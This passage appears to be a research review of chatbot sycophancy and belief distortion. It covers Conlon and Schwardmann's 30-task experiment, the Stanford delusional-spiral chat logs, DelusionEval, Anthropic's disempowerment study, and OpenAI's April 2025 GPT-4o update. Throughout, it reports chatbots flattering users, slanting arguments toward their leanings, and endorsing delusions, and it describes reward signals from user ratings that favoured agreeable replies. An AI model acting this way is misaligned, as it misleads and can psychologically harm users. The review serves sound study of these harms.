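Participants didn't give a number before the chat, so the experiment compares groups and can't show how far any one person moved. Divergence is the average final choice of people who first leaned towards the higher end of the scale minus the average final choice of people who first leaned towards the lower end. A chatbot's effect is the divergence among people who used it minus the divergence in the no-chat condition.

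Suppose people choose a number from 0 to 100. Without a chat, those who leaned up choose 70 on average and those who leaned down choose 40, a gap of 30. After a chat, the averages are 66 and 44, a gap of 22. The effect is −8, which means choices converged. If the averages had been 75 and 35, the effect would have been +10, and choices would have diverged. If the chatbot had persuaded everyone to go ten points higher, to 80 and 50, the gap would still be 30. The measure detects a chatbot that amplifies people's own leanings, but not one that pushes everybody equally in the same direction. Unlike attitude extremity, it can be used for choices that have no midpoint, such as a price for coffee.

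A gap can also shrink without anyone changing sides. In an earlier version of the paper, Conlon and Schwardmann wrote that AI advice "depolarizes" choices. In the revised version, they write that it makes choices converge, a more modest description of a move from 70 to 66.

To combine tasks with different scales, the researchers divided every choice by the standard deviation of choices in the no-chat condition. Without a chat, the gap between the two groups averaged 1.03 standard deviations. The ordinary chatbot narrowed it by 0.22, or about a fifth, and the two groups moved by nearly equal amounts. The estimated gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only the coffee task showed even marginal evidence of divergence (p = 0.054), and one or two such results are likely by chance in 30 tests.

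Three yes-or-no tasks inflate the figure of 0.22. If nearly everyone who leans towards "cooperate" does cooperate, any wavering can only narrow the gap. When the researchers replaced these choices with ratings of how sure people were, the convergence fell to about 0.14 standard deviations, still well above zero.

With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.03 standard deviations smaller than with no chat, which is indistinguishable from no change. Given the margin of error, the chatbot could have widened the gap by at most about 0.04 standard deviations.

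After choosing, people rated how sure they were that the best choice lay above a set threshold and not below it, such as $1.50 in the $3 task. With the more sycophantic chatbot, these ratings were 0.12 standard deviations further apart than with no chat. People made roughly the choices they would have made alone, but they were surer of being on the right side of the threshold. The ordinary chatbot had no such effect and, if anything, brought the ratings slightly closer together. The confidence result is arguably more relevant to research on belief distortion than the result on choices, but it is in an appendix, and the abstract mentions only choices.

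### Sycophancy as a surrogate outcome

Someone who read only the ordinary chatbot's transcripts would have come away with a different impression. A language model compared each conversation with a list of 201 considerations for and against the possible choices. On average, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

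A surrogate outcome is something researchers measure because the outcome they care about is harder to observe, as when they record cholesterol in a drug trial instead of waiting for heart attacks. It is useful only if changes in it reliably accompany changes in the real outcome. The ordinary chatbot moved users away from their own leanings, although someone who had only the transcripts would reasonably have expected it to push them further along.

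Experts made this mistake too. Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82.3% predicted that choices would diverge if it was. The survey mentioned sycophancy just before asking for the second prediction, which may have made harm seem more likely. Even so, expert consensus that a sycophantic chatbot must distort judgement is weak evidence that it does.

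The surrogate is still somewhat informative, because choices converged less in the tasks and conditions where a larger share of the chatbot's considerations supported the user. A straight line through the averages for the two chatbots reaches zero convergence at a share of about 80%. By that rough extrapolation, a chatbot would have to raise four considerations in the user's favour for every one against before it drove choices further apart than no chat did.

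The share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than ratings of how far the chatbot agreed with them, and ratings of flattery predicted them least well. This agrees with the third political experiment and suggests that researchers who can't measure the effect on people would do better to count arguments than to rate how warm or gushing a chatbot is.

### How slanted advice can bring people together

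The researchers offer a simple model of why a sycophantic chatbot might narrow the gap. In the model, the chatbot estimates the best choice and shifts that estimate towards the user's leaning by an amount called the slant. The user corrects the shifted estimate for the slant she expects, then moves part of the way towards the result.

In the earlier example, the two groups start at 70 and 40, the chatbot's own estimate is 55, and users move 4/15 of the way towards their interpretation of the advice.

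| Chatbot's slant | Slant users expect | Advice to each group | Final averages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | – | 70 and 40 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | 65 and 45 | 66 and 44 | 22 |
| 10 | 0 | 65 and 45 | 68.7 and 41.3 | 27.3 |
| 25 | 10 | 80 and 30 | 70 and 40 | 30 |
| 35 | 10 | 90 and 20 | 72.7 and 37.3 | 35.3 |

Users who correctly anticipate the slant converge as much as they would with honest advice. Users who expect no slant still converge a little, because the slanted advice is less extreme than their own view. Choices diverge only when the chatbot is much more sycophantic than people expect. The slant of 25 reproduces the result for the more sycophantic chatbot, which left the gap about as wide as it would have been with no chat.

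In the number-rule experiment, by contrast, people seem to have taken the chatbot's examples as a fair sample. They may have had less reason to distrust an example like 8-10-12 than a compliment on their reasoning.

The model also bears on the worry that heavy users of AI are the most susceptible. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who use AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that infrequent users underestimate the slant. If that were the whole explanation, the same difference should appear with the more sycophantic chatbot, since infrequent users would still discount its advice too little, but the change there was −0.03 in both groups. A simpler explanation fits better: frequent users, who also found the chats considerably more useful, give the advice more weight. Doing so is harmless while the advice is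 fairly good, but it doesn't protect them in the way that knowing how far to discount the advice would.

### What the comparison group decides

With three conditions, the same data answer three different questions.

| Comparison | Change in the gap (standard deviations) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot against no chat | −0.22 | What does consulting a typical chatbot do? |
| More sycophantic chatbot against no chat | −0.03 | What does consulting a very agreeable one do? |
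| More sycophantic against ordinary | +0.18 | What does extra sycophancy do? |

Without a no-chat condition, the study would have produced only the last row. The researchers could have correctly reported that a more sycophantic chatbot leaves people's choices further apart, and most readers would have concluded that chatbots polarise decisions. The one-point gap in the live chats about personal conflicts is ambiguous in the same way.

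A no-chat group also has to do everything else that the chat groups do. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants for their leaning before every decision in all conditions, which makes the gap comparable. They gave the no-chat group no task to match the three minutes that others spent chatting, so some of the convergence could come from extra time to think. They found no link between chat length and the amount of convergence, but all the chats lasted about two and a half to four minutes, which leaves little variation to test.

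In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity after talking to ChatGPT, to another participant or, in the control group, to nobody. ChatGPT affirmed the plans of 87% of the people it advised, while human advisers affirmed 47%. Average donations were £25.80 after ChatGPT's advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

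This is another large difference in sycophancy with no apparent effect on behaviour, but opposite changes could have cancelled out in the average, as with political attitudes. The gap between people with opposite leanings would reveal this, but nobody can calculate it for the no-advice group because only people who were about to receive advice stated a preference beforehand. The comparison of averages is also imprecise, with a margin of error from about £10 less with ChatGPT than with no advice to about £1 more.

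The same experiment shows that testing a chatbot without users can be a poor guide to the advice it gives them. When Maier and colleagues put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, the donations it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90.

### Confidence that rises with accuracy

Seven of the 30 tasks have a correct answer. In one of them, someone draws a red marble from a bag that contains either 60% or 40% red marbles. The bag with 40% was twice as likely to be chosen as the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the marble came from the mostly red bag is 43%, so a person who answers 60% is 17 percentage points too confident. This is one of the few tasks in which we know exactly how confident a person should be.

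Across the seven tasks, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the ordinary chatbot than with no chat. People also became about 0.15 standard deviations more certain that the best answer was close to their own. If researchers counted every rise in confidence as distortion, they would record this one as harm, even though people had become more accurate and had some reason to be more confident.

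The two figures don't show that confidence rose by the right amount, because each is in standard deviations of a different quantity. To calculate overconfidence, we would need both as percentages.

Increased certainty was probably less justified with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty by about 0.17 standard deviations, at least as much as the ordinary one did. It reduced errors by 0.10 in one analysis and 0.04 in another, and the smaller figure is indistinguishable from zero. For the 23 tasks without a correct answer, certainty rose by about 0.13 standard deviations with the ordinary chatbot and 0.20 with the more sycophantic one. Nobody can say whether those increases were warranted. Most decisions people take to a chatbot about their own lives also lack a correct answer.

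Confidence can also rise while accuracy falls. In the film-trivia experiment, where the AI was nearly always wrong, Marcoccia and colleagues found this even when people won or lost money on each answer. If a trial reports only confidence, readers can't tell whether participants learned something or were misled.

### How far the result reaches

Three minutes is a short time, and the researchers chose the problems. Few people have already thought about how much cola an imaginary business should produce, or would feel foolish changing their answer. Participants sent a ready-made opening message, which only 14% of them edited, and moved on to an unrelated task after each decision. Convergence did not weaken over the ten tasks, but this doesn't show what would happen over ten conversations about the same idea. The researchers warn that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's choices in matters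 closer to their identity. In the tasks with a moral element, the ordinary chatbot's effect was −0.07, which was not clearly different from zero.

The researchers have stronger evidence that the chatbots they picked were not unusually mild. They sent their 60 standard opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it, but 73.5% were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than its more sycophantic one. Sycophancy has shown no clear trend since 2024. However, these figures cover only each model's first reply to a stranger, and the Penn State researchers found that two weeks of ordinary use made most of the models they tested more agreeable.

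Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and slightly less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. This doesn't contradict the studies in which users preferred supportive chatbots, because those compared them with neutral or critical ones. People may like about as much agreement as commercial chatbots already give. When participants could say which tasks they would rather discuss with a chatbot, they favoured complex ones and ones with a correct answer, and choices converged at least as much in the tasks they picked. But they couldn't choose to talk for an hour or come back the next day, so the result doesn't cover people who seek out a chatbot for reassurance.

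The average may also hide people whom the chatbot harms. If the gap narrowed by 0.27 standard deviations among nine-tenths of people and widened by 0.25 among the rest, the average would still be a convergence of 0.22. There is a hint of such a split with the more sycophantic chatbot, where choices converged by 0.11 among people who already use AI for personal advice and moved apart by 0.07 among people who don't. The 0.07 alone could be chance, and this was one of several subgroup comparisons, but the difference between the two groups was statistically significant. Since everyone did several tasks in each condition, the researchers could use the existing data to estimate how much the effect varies from person to person. Asking people for a provisional number before the chat, and not only a direction, would make that estimate much more precise, though they might then feel bound to stick to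 their number.

Finally, people who converge may be converging on a mistake. In the example with averages of 70 and 40, suppose the right answer is 80. Before the chat, the errors are 10 and 40, an average of 25. After the chat, the averages are 66 and 44, so the errors are 14 and 36. The average error is still 25 because one group moved towards the right answer by as much as the other moved away from it.

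An experiment with professional analysts shows that the view a person and an AI come to share can be arbitrary. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal analysis a dataset to analyse and a policy recommendation to write. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) explains that they worked with Claude Code, a programming agent. Four analytical decisions each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this, and they chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

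If every agent had favoured the same options, as copies of one commercial model might, the analysts would have agreed with each other far more, and a measure of divergence would have shown convergence. The analysts' own accounts would not have revealed the agents' influence. When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

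## Chat logs from people who report harm

It would be unethical to lead volunteers into a delusion over several months, so experiments can't show how the most serious cases develop. But researchers can study the conversations that some of the people affected have kept. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, a team led from Stanford University (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) collected and studied the logs of 19 people who, by their own or their family's account, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the chatbot, it was GPT-4o 81% of the time.

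Some participants answered an online survey, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. About half had worked on pseudoscientific theories with the chatbot, such as a way to travel faster than light, and about half had discussed whether the chatbot was sentient. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusion, so everyone in the sample already had the outcome being studied. One person supplied 121,415 messages and another 125, and the two longest logs make up almost half of the total. A percentage of all messages therefore mostly reflects a few very heavy users.

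### Coding the messages

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, each for something a user or chatbot might do in a single message. A message counts as delusional if the writer explicitly endorses something impossible or extremely implausible "relative to shared reality" and seems to mean it. Fiction, jokes and widely held beliefs such as astrology or common religions don't count.

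Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, then scored every message from 0 to 10 on each code that applied to its sender, using the three preceding messages as context. A score of at least 7, or 9 for some codes, counted as a match. *The Dynamics of Delusion*, which analyses the same logs, reports that this method classified 27,677 user messages (15.3%) and 59,822 chatbot messages (28.6%) as endorsing delusional content.

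To check the coding, three researchers independently labeled 560 messages, 20 for each code, without seeing the model's labels. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 among the researchers and 0.57 between the model and the researchers' majority label. For the delusion codes, the model's agreement with the majority was lower, at 0.40 for user messages and 0.49 for chatbot messages. Of the 20 user messages checked for delusions, the model flagged 12, and the majority agreed on 8 of those. The majority also found delusions in 2 of the 8 messages the model had not flagged. The figure of 15.3% could therefore be too high or too low, and twenty messages are too few to correct it.

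Some of the other codes are much less reliable. The model flagged 37.5% of chatbot messages as attributing grand significance to the user or their ideas. In the check, it flagged 13 messages for this, but a majority of the three raters agreed on only 4, and all three never agreed on any message. For suicidal and violent thoughts, where mistakes matter most, two researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

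### A model of mutual influence

Chatbots endorsed delusions more often than users did, but the totals don't show who influenced whom. *The Dynamics of Delusion* approaches this with a statistical model that predicts, from the earlier messages in a conversation, whether the next one will endorse a delusion. The model has four pathways: the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on their own later messages. It works as follows:

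1. Each pathway has a running total, *z*, which starts at zero in every conversation. Each message that endorses a delusion adds one to the totals of the two pathways that start from its sender. Other messages add nothing.
2. The total shrinks by a fixed proportion at every turn of the person or chatbot being influenced. If *u* is the number of new delusional messages and *λ* is the pathway's rate of decay, the new total is e^(−*λ*) × (*z* + *u*).
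3. The model multiplies each total by the strength of its pathway, *β*, and adds the results to a baseline for that speaker. The sum is the logarithm of the odds that the speaker's next message endorses a delusion.

For a typical user in the sample, the baseline probability is 4.8%. Suppose the chatbot sends one delusional message. With a decay rate of 0.86, 42% of the message's influence remains at the user's next turn. The strength of this pathway is 1.25, so the log-odds rise by 0.53 (0.42 × 1.25). This multiplies the odds by 1.7 and raises the probability to 7.9%. If neither party endorses anything delusional in the meantime, the probability falls to 6.0% one turn later.

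The table shows the same calculation for the published estimates of all four pathways. Each figure is the factor by which one delusional message multiplies the odds of another.

| Influence | Next turn | Second turn | Third turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| User on own later messages | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 |

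Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The half-life was 0.46 turns for the users' influence and 0.81 for the chatbot's, so most of either effect was gone within two turns.

The strongest of the four pathways was the influence of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. This influence had a half-life of 2.5 turns, long enough for the effects of successive messages to accumulate. By the model's estimates, a typical chatbot has a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion in its next reply if the conversation contains no earlier delusional messages, and about a 77% chance after ten delusional replies in a row, even if the user has endorsed no delusions. Across all the logs, this pathway added an average of 1.09 to the log-odds, while each of the other three added between 0.24 and 0.39.

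Sycophancy may be only part of the problem, because a chatbot can keep endorsing a delusion after the user has stopped asking for agreement. The researchers recommend testing both whether chatbots avoid bad replies and whether they can recover after giving one.

### Why better prediction doesn't prove influence

The researchers compared this two-way model with a one-way version in which the chatbot echoes the user but does not influence them. The two-way model fitted much better, with a test statistic of 2,988. That statistic would typically be about 3 if the chatbot's messages added no information. Knowing what the chatbot has just written therefore helps predict whether the user will endorse a delusion, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

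The improvement is statistically beyond doubt but small for any one message. Averaged over about 181,000 user messages, it is an increase of less than 1% in the probability the model typically assigned to what the user actually did.

Economists call this kind of predictive relationship Granger causality. Causes come before their effects, so a real influence should produce it, but other things can produce it too. Suppose a man plans to tell the chatbot his theory of time and starts with an ordinary question about clocks. The chatbot replies that time is a conscious being, and he then explains his theory. The model's estimate of the chatbot's influence would rise, even though he held the theory before the conversation. A sleepless night or a change of subject could also make both sides' messages more delusional for a while.

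The coding method may make the chatbot's influence on users look larger than it is. Gemini coded each message with the three before it as context, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could make an ambiguous answer from the user, such as "yes, exactly", look delusional. The chatbot's estimated influence fades over roughly the same few messages, which is consistent with this bias. Having people code a sample of user messages with the chatbot's replies hidden would show how large the bias is.

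The sample also excludes people who dismissed similar grandiose replies, so the estimates may greatly exaggerate how much such replies influence most users. The researchers acknowledge that their results apply to 19 people with relatively severe episodes and that temporal order doesn't prove causation. Their model also leaves out the chatbot's refusals and corrections, so it can't show whether a good reply would have helped.

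### Replaying the conversations to other chatbots

The chatbot's side of the exchange is much easier to experiment on. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 stretches of conversation, most close to 20 messages long, from 18 of these users. At each user message, they gave the chatbot under test the original conversation up to that point and had it write the next reply. Another language model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply on one of 16 codes. The researchers then discarded the reply and continued with the original conversation, so the user's next message always answered the original chatbot.

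When the researchers reran these stretches of chat, GPT-4o's replies matched the codes for delusional content 50.3% of the time, and replies from GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, matched 15.6% of the time. That difference of about 35 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the improvement between the two models than the 71-point drop from the original replies, which matched 86.2% of the time. The researchers had picked these stretches because the original replies were bad, so almost any new set of replies would look better, even from GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals. The original chats may also have included stored memories or hidden instructions that encouraged worse replies and that the test can't reproduce.

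Every 100 earlier messages in the chat history raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional replies by about 4 points, even after the researchers allowed for how often its earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. A safety test with only one question and one answer would not detect this effect.

DelusionEval measures chatbots' replies rather than users' beliefs, so its score is a surrogate outcome, like the share of supporting considerations in the thirty-decision experiment. If GPT-5.4 had told one of these users that his theory was mistaken, he might have reconsidered, argued, or gone back to a chatbot that agreed with him. The replay can't show which he would have done, because his next message is already fixed. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score doesn't show that a chatbot is clinically safe.

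### Written reports of harm

Many more people can describe what happened to them than can share their chat logs. For *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians coded 185 reports that people submitted through the Human Line Project's website. The people affected submitted 95 of them, and relatives, partners and others submitted 90. The clinicians judged that 102 reports (55.1%) described delusional beliefs, and in 50 of those they found that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

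Two clinicians coded each report, and a third settled disagreements. Kappa ranged from 0.44 to 0.80 for features of the episode, themes of belief and the chatbot's behaviour. It was 0.52 for whether the person had delusions at all. The researchers suggest that this was hard to judge because short accounts written afterwards did not always describe how convinced the person was or whether they had tested the belief. Anyone studying milder distortion needs these two details most. Agreement was even lower for some outcomes, such as recovery (0.35).

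The results also depend heavily on who wrote the report. Loss of insight was 37.9 percentage points more common in second-hand reports than in first-hand ones. People who have lost insight may not know it, or relatives may write mainly about the worst cases. Either way, a study that relied only on first-hand reports would probably miss some of the most affected people.

Morrin and colleagues describe their findings as an early warning signal, not an estimate of how common such harm is or evidence that chatbots cause it. The reports also don't independently confirm the Stanford findings, because the Human Line Project helped supply both sets of cases and some people may be in both.

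### A week of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, can study people who have never reported harm. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for "disempowerment", which includes a user's beliefs about reality becoming less accurate. The researchers could rarely observe this directly, so they mainly measured reality distortion potential, meaning that a conversation could lead the user to form distorted beliefs. The table shortens their definitions and gives the rates from Anthropic's own summary.

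| Level | What the chatbot does | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | Is sycophantic, or leaves a minor factual error uncorrected | 1 in 60 |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged, or gives biased information | 1 in 245 |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs, or provides fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 |

All three levels describe the chatbot's behaviour, so this too is a surrogate outcome. The top level could also include behaviours as different as inventing a reference for a student's essay and confirming a user's belief in a government plot.

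A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, assigned the levels, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rater who called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the right answer for all but the severe ones. The important boundary for subclinical harm is between "none" and "mild", and the 95% figure doesn't measure how well the model told those two levels apart.

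The researchers also looked for signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or acting on the belief. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, or about 1 in 2,100. They think the true rate is probably higher, since people may change their minds without showing it in the chat. But when an event is this rare, a few mistakes can also inflate the figure. If the model wrongly flagged just one conversation in 4,000, those errors would account for about half of the cases.

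In conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, the distortion usually escalated, and users rarely tested the claims against reality. This pattern has the same selection problem as the Stanford logs. If a user voiced a suspicion, Claude questioned it and the user dropped it, the conversation would probably not have reached the moderate level, so the researchers would not have counted it.

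### Signs of milder change

These projects coded logs for plainly implausible claims or bad replies. Logs could also show smaller changes, such as growing certainty about an ordinary belief. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found more words expressing certainty in simulated delusional conversations than in simulated ones without delusions. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *AI Psychosis*, built simulated users from people's Reddit posting histories and scored the intensity of delusional language at each turn. The score rose for users based on people who had already posted delusion-related material and stayed level or fell for the others. Software can evidently track such changes through a conversation, but language models wrote the users' messages in both studies, so neither shows how real people's language changes.

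Counting words such as "definitely" would miss some of the most telling shifts in certainty. The woman who suspects her food supplement might first ask, "Could the supplement be causing my headaches?" A week later she might ask, "Since the supplement gives me headaches, what else should I avoid?" In the second question she takes the claim for granted without using any word for certainty. Researchers would do better to pick one claim in each log and code whether the user questions it, treats it as possible, asserts it or assumes it in each message. Even then, some of the change might come from familiarity, because people tend to stop repeating "I think" once a topic is established.

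A decline in requests for criticism is another possible sign. Researchers could count questions like "What am I missing?" as a share of the messages about the claim. However, someone who stops asking the chatbot for objections may have asked her doctor instead. Researchers would learn more by finding each point where the chatbot or an outside source contradicts the user, and coding whether she weighs the objection, ignores it or explains it away. This would roughly measure self-correction in everyday use.

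When a ChatGPT user asks for a new version of a reply or edits an earlier message, the conversation splits into branches, which are included in the exported files. The Stanford researchers kept only one branch of each conversation so that they could analyse it as a single sequence. The discarded branches might show whether people tend to ask for another answer when the first one disagrees with them.

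### What people type and what they believe

People write things to chatbots that they don't believe. They tell stories, play roles, exaggerate, or try out ideas. One participant in the Stanford study began by writing fiction with a chatbot but came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters. The text may look much the same before and after such a change.

People also leave out much of what they believe. Someone completely convinced of a delusion may spend most of the day asking about recipes and spreadsheets. The 15.3% figure therefore doesn't show how convinced the users were, and may be a better guide to how much the ideas preoccupied them. The researchers also had no diagnoses or hospital records to compare with most of the logs. A future study could ask volunteers to donate their logs and to rate, every week, their confidence in a few personal beliefs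 from 0 to 100. Researchers could then see which features of the text, if any, rise and fall with the ratings.

### The missing comparison group

More than 70% of the chatbot messages in the Stanford logs showed sycophancy, but nobody has applied the same codes to similar logs from people who came to no harm. If those logs showed a similar rate, sycophancy alone could hardly explain why only some people developed delusions. Moore and colleagues don't claim that their codes can distinguish delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

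A useful comparison group would be people who used the same chatbot for about as long, in the same months and on similar topics. Whoever codes the messages should not know which group each one comes from. This comparison could identify early differences between the groups, but the people who came to harm might have been more vulnerable to begin with. To separate the chatbot's effect from the user's history, researchers would need to collect logs within a randomised trial with a no-chat control. The control group would have no logs, so the trial would also need a measure of belief that everyone can complete. The logs would help explain how any difference in belief arose.

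### Privacy

A long chat log may contain a person's diagnoses, sexual fantasies and quarrels, along with the names of relatives who never agreed to take part. For DelusionEval, software replaced names and other identifiers, and eight researchers checked the results by hand. They could check reliably only for short stretches, so they did not release the longer histories. Other scientists can therefore check how a chatbot responds over about 20 messages, but not how a belief changes over months.

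Anthropic protected its users' privacy by having software classify and summarise the conversations, so no researcher read them. Because it analysed each conversation separately, it can't show whether the same person became surer of a belief from one week to the next.

The mutual-influence model suggests a compromise, because fitting it requires only a yes or no for each message, not the text. Software could code the messages on the user's own computer and send researchers only the codes, their order, and the person's weekly confidence ratings. Researchers would still have to read some full conversations, with consent, to check the software's coding. *The Dynamics of Delusion* also warns against using its present coding method to diagnose people, screen populations or restrict accounts. A third of the flagged user messages in the validation check were false alarms, so many people would come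 under suspicion for something they had not meant.

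## A model update as a natural experiment: ChatGPT in April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, the model behind most of the Stanford logs, markedly more sycophantic for a few days. OpenAI changed the model for nearly everyone at once, for reasons unrelated to any particular user's beliefs. Economists call such an event a natural experiment because it can resemble random assignment even though no researcher planned it.

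According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

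OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding replies that score well on several measures, called reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI did not require any test for sycophancy before a release, and the results of the automated tests it did run looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had run an A/B test, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users, normally at random. The small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

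If OpenAI assigned those users at random, it had already run a controlled trial of a more sycophantic chatbot in everyday use. The company recorded thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage. If it had also asked users a few questions about how sure they were of their beliefs, the results would have been the best available evidence on belief distortion.

A second sudden change came in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI finally removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI (2026), so the August switch affected far more people. The switch reduced their exposure to sycophancy but did not end it. In tests of the chat interface, *LLM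 Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

### What researchers have measured so far

No published study appears to have used either change to estimate an effect on users' beliefs. The closest, *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), scored the emotional tone of the words in 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Before GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the posts had been growing more positive by 0.00017 points a day. Afterwards they grew more negative by 0.00033 points a day. At these rates, tone after 100 days would be 0.05 points below the earlier trend.

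Some of this may come from how the researchers collected the posts. Between October and December 2025, they started from Reddit's lists of the highest-scoring and newest posts. The newest posts were probably all written after the switch, so the earlier period may have too many popular posts, which may be more cheerful. In any case, sadness about losing a chatbot is not a distorted belief. Beliefs come up only in the interviews, where a few people credited their AI companion with major changes in their beliefs, such as leaving a religion.

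*Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts from a general forum. In the week after GPT-5's release, 27% of posts complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations, and at least 30% of those complaints involved emotional support or attachment. Posts about therapy and companionship began to rise around GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. The paper makes no formal causal claims. Its method allowed trends to change only on major release dates, so it would have attributed a change with any other cause to a nearby release.

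Other work on the withdrawal, including *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) and *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), documents attachment and grief. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, did look for complaints about delusions, but the posts they studied date from July to December 2025, so none predate the April update.

The reports of harm collected through the Human Line Project weakly suggest that the update had an effect. Morrin and colleagues had a starting date for 86 of the 185 cases, and most of these began between April and September 2025. They mention the April update as a possible reason, but note that OpenAI introduced memory across conversations in the same month and that chatbot use was growing anyway. The reporting form also didn't open until August 2025, so it may have attracted people with recent experiences.

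### Before and after

Suppose researchers had been asking a panel of ChatGPT users every day since March to rate their certainty about a few personal beliefs. Average certainty stays at 62 until the update, then rises to 65 over that weekend. Using this before-and-after series, the researchers would attribute the 3-point rise to the update, assuming that certainty would otherwise have stayed at 62.

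The new memory feature could violate that assumption, as could any other event that month. The update's withdrawal provides a partial check, because a short-lived effect of the update should fade after 29 April, whereas an effect of memory should continue. But once people read that ChatGPT had been flattering them, they might lower their ratings even if the flattery had never influenced them.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) applied a similar design to earlier changes of GPT version in 2023 and 2024, using conversations from a public website offering access to ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downwards at all three switches the researchers could test. Estimates from following individual heavy users went in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant. The researchers call this early-stage evidence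 because other things also change over time. Less variety in users' messages also doesn't show that users are more certain of what they wrote.

### ChatGPT users and other users

A comparison group can remove the influence of events that affect everyone. If certainty rose from 62 to 65 among ChatGPT users and from 60 to 61 among users of an unchanged chatbot, the estimated effect of the update would be 2 points (3 − 1). This estimate assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the update, even if they started at different levels.

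Researchers can test this by repeating the calculation for dates with no relevant event. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) did this for 66 dates. For one outcome, all 66 estimates were negative, and the estimate for ChatGPT's launch fell within their range. The groups were evidently diverging anyway, and a researcher who had looked only at the launch might have attributed the divergence to ChatGPT.

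The final retirement of GPT-4o allows a comparison between ChatGPT users who lost the model and those who still had it. Most users lost it on 13 February 2026, but business and education customers kept it inside custom chatbots for another seven weeks, until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. But an employee using a custom chatbot for work may have little in common with someone who confided in GPT-4o every night. People who lost the model could also look for a substitute, and some of those Lee and colleagues interviewed had recreated their companions on other companies' chatbots.

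### Heavy and light users

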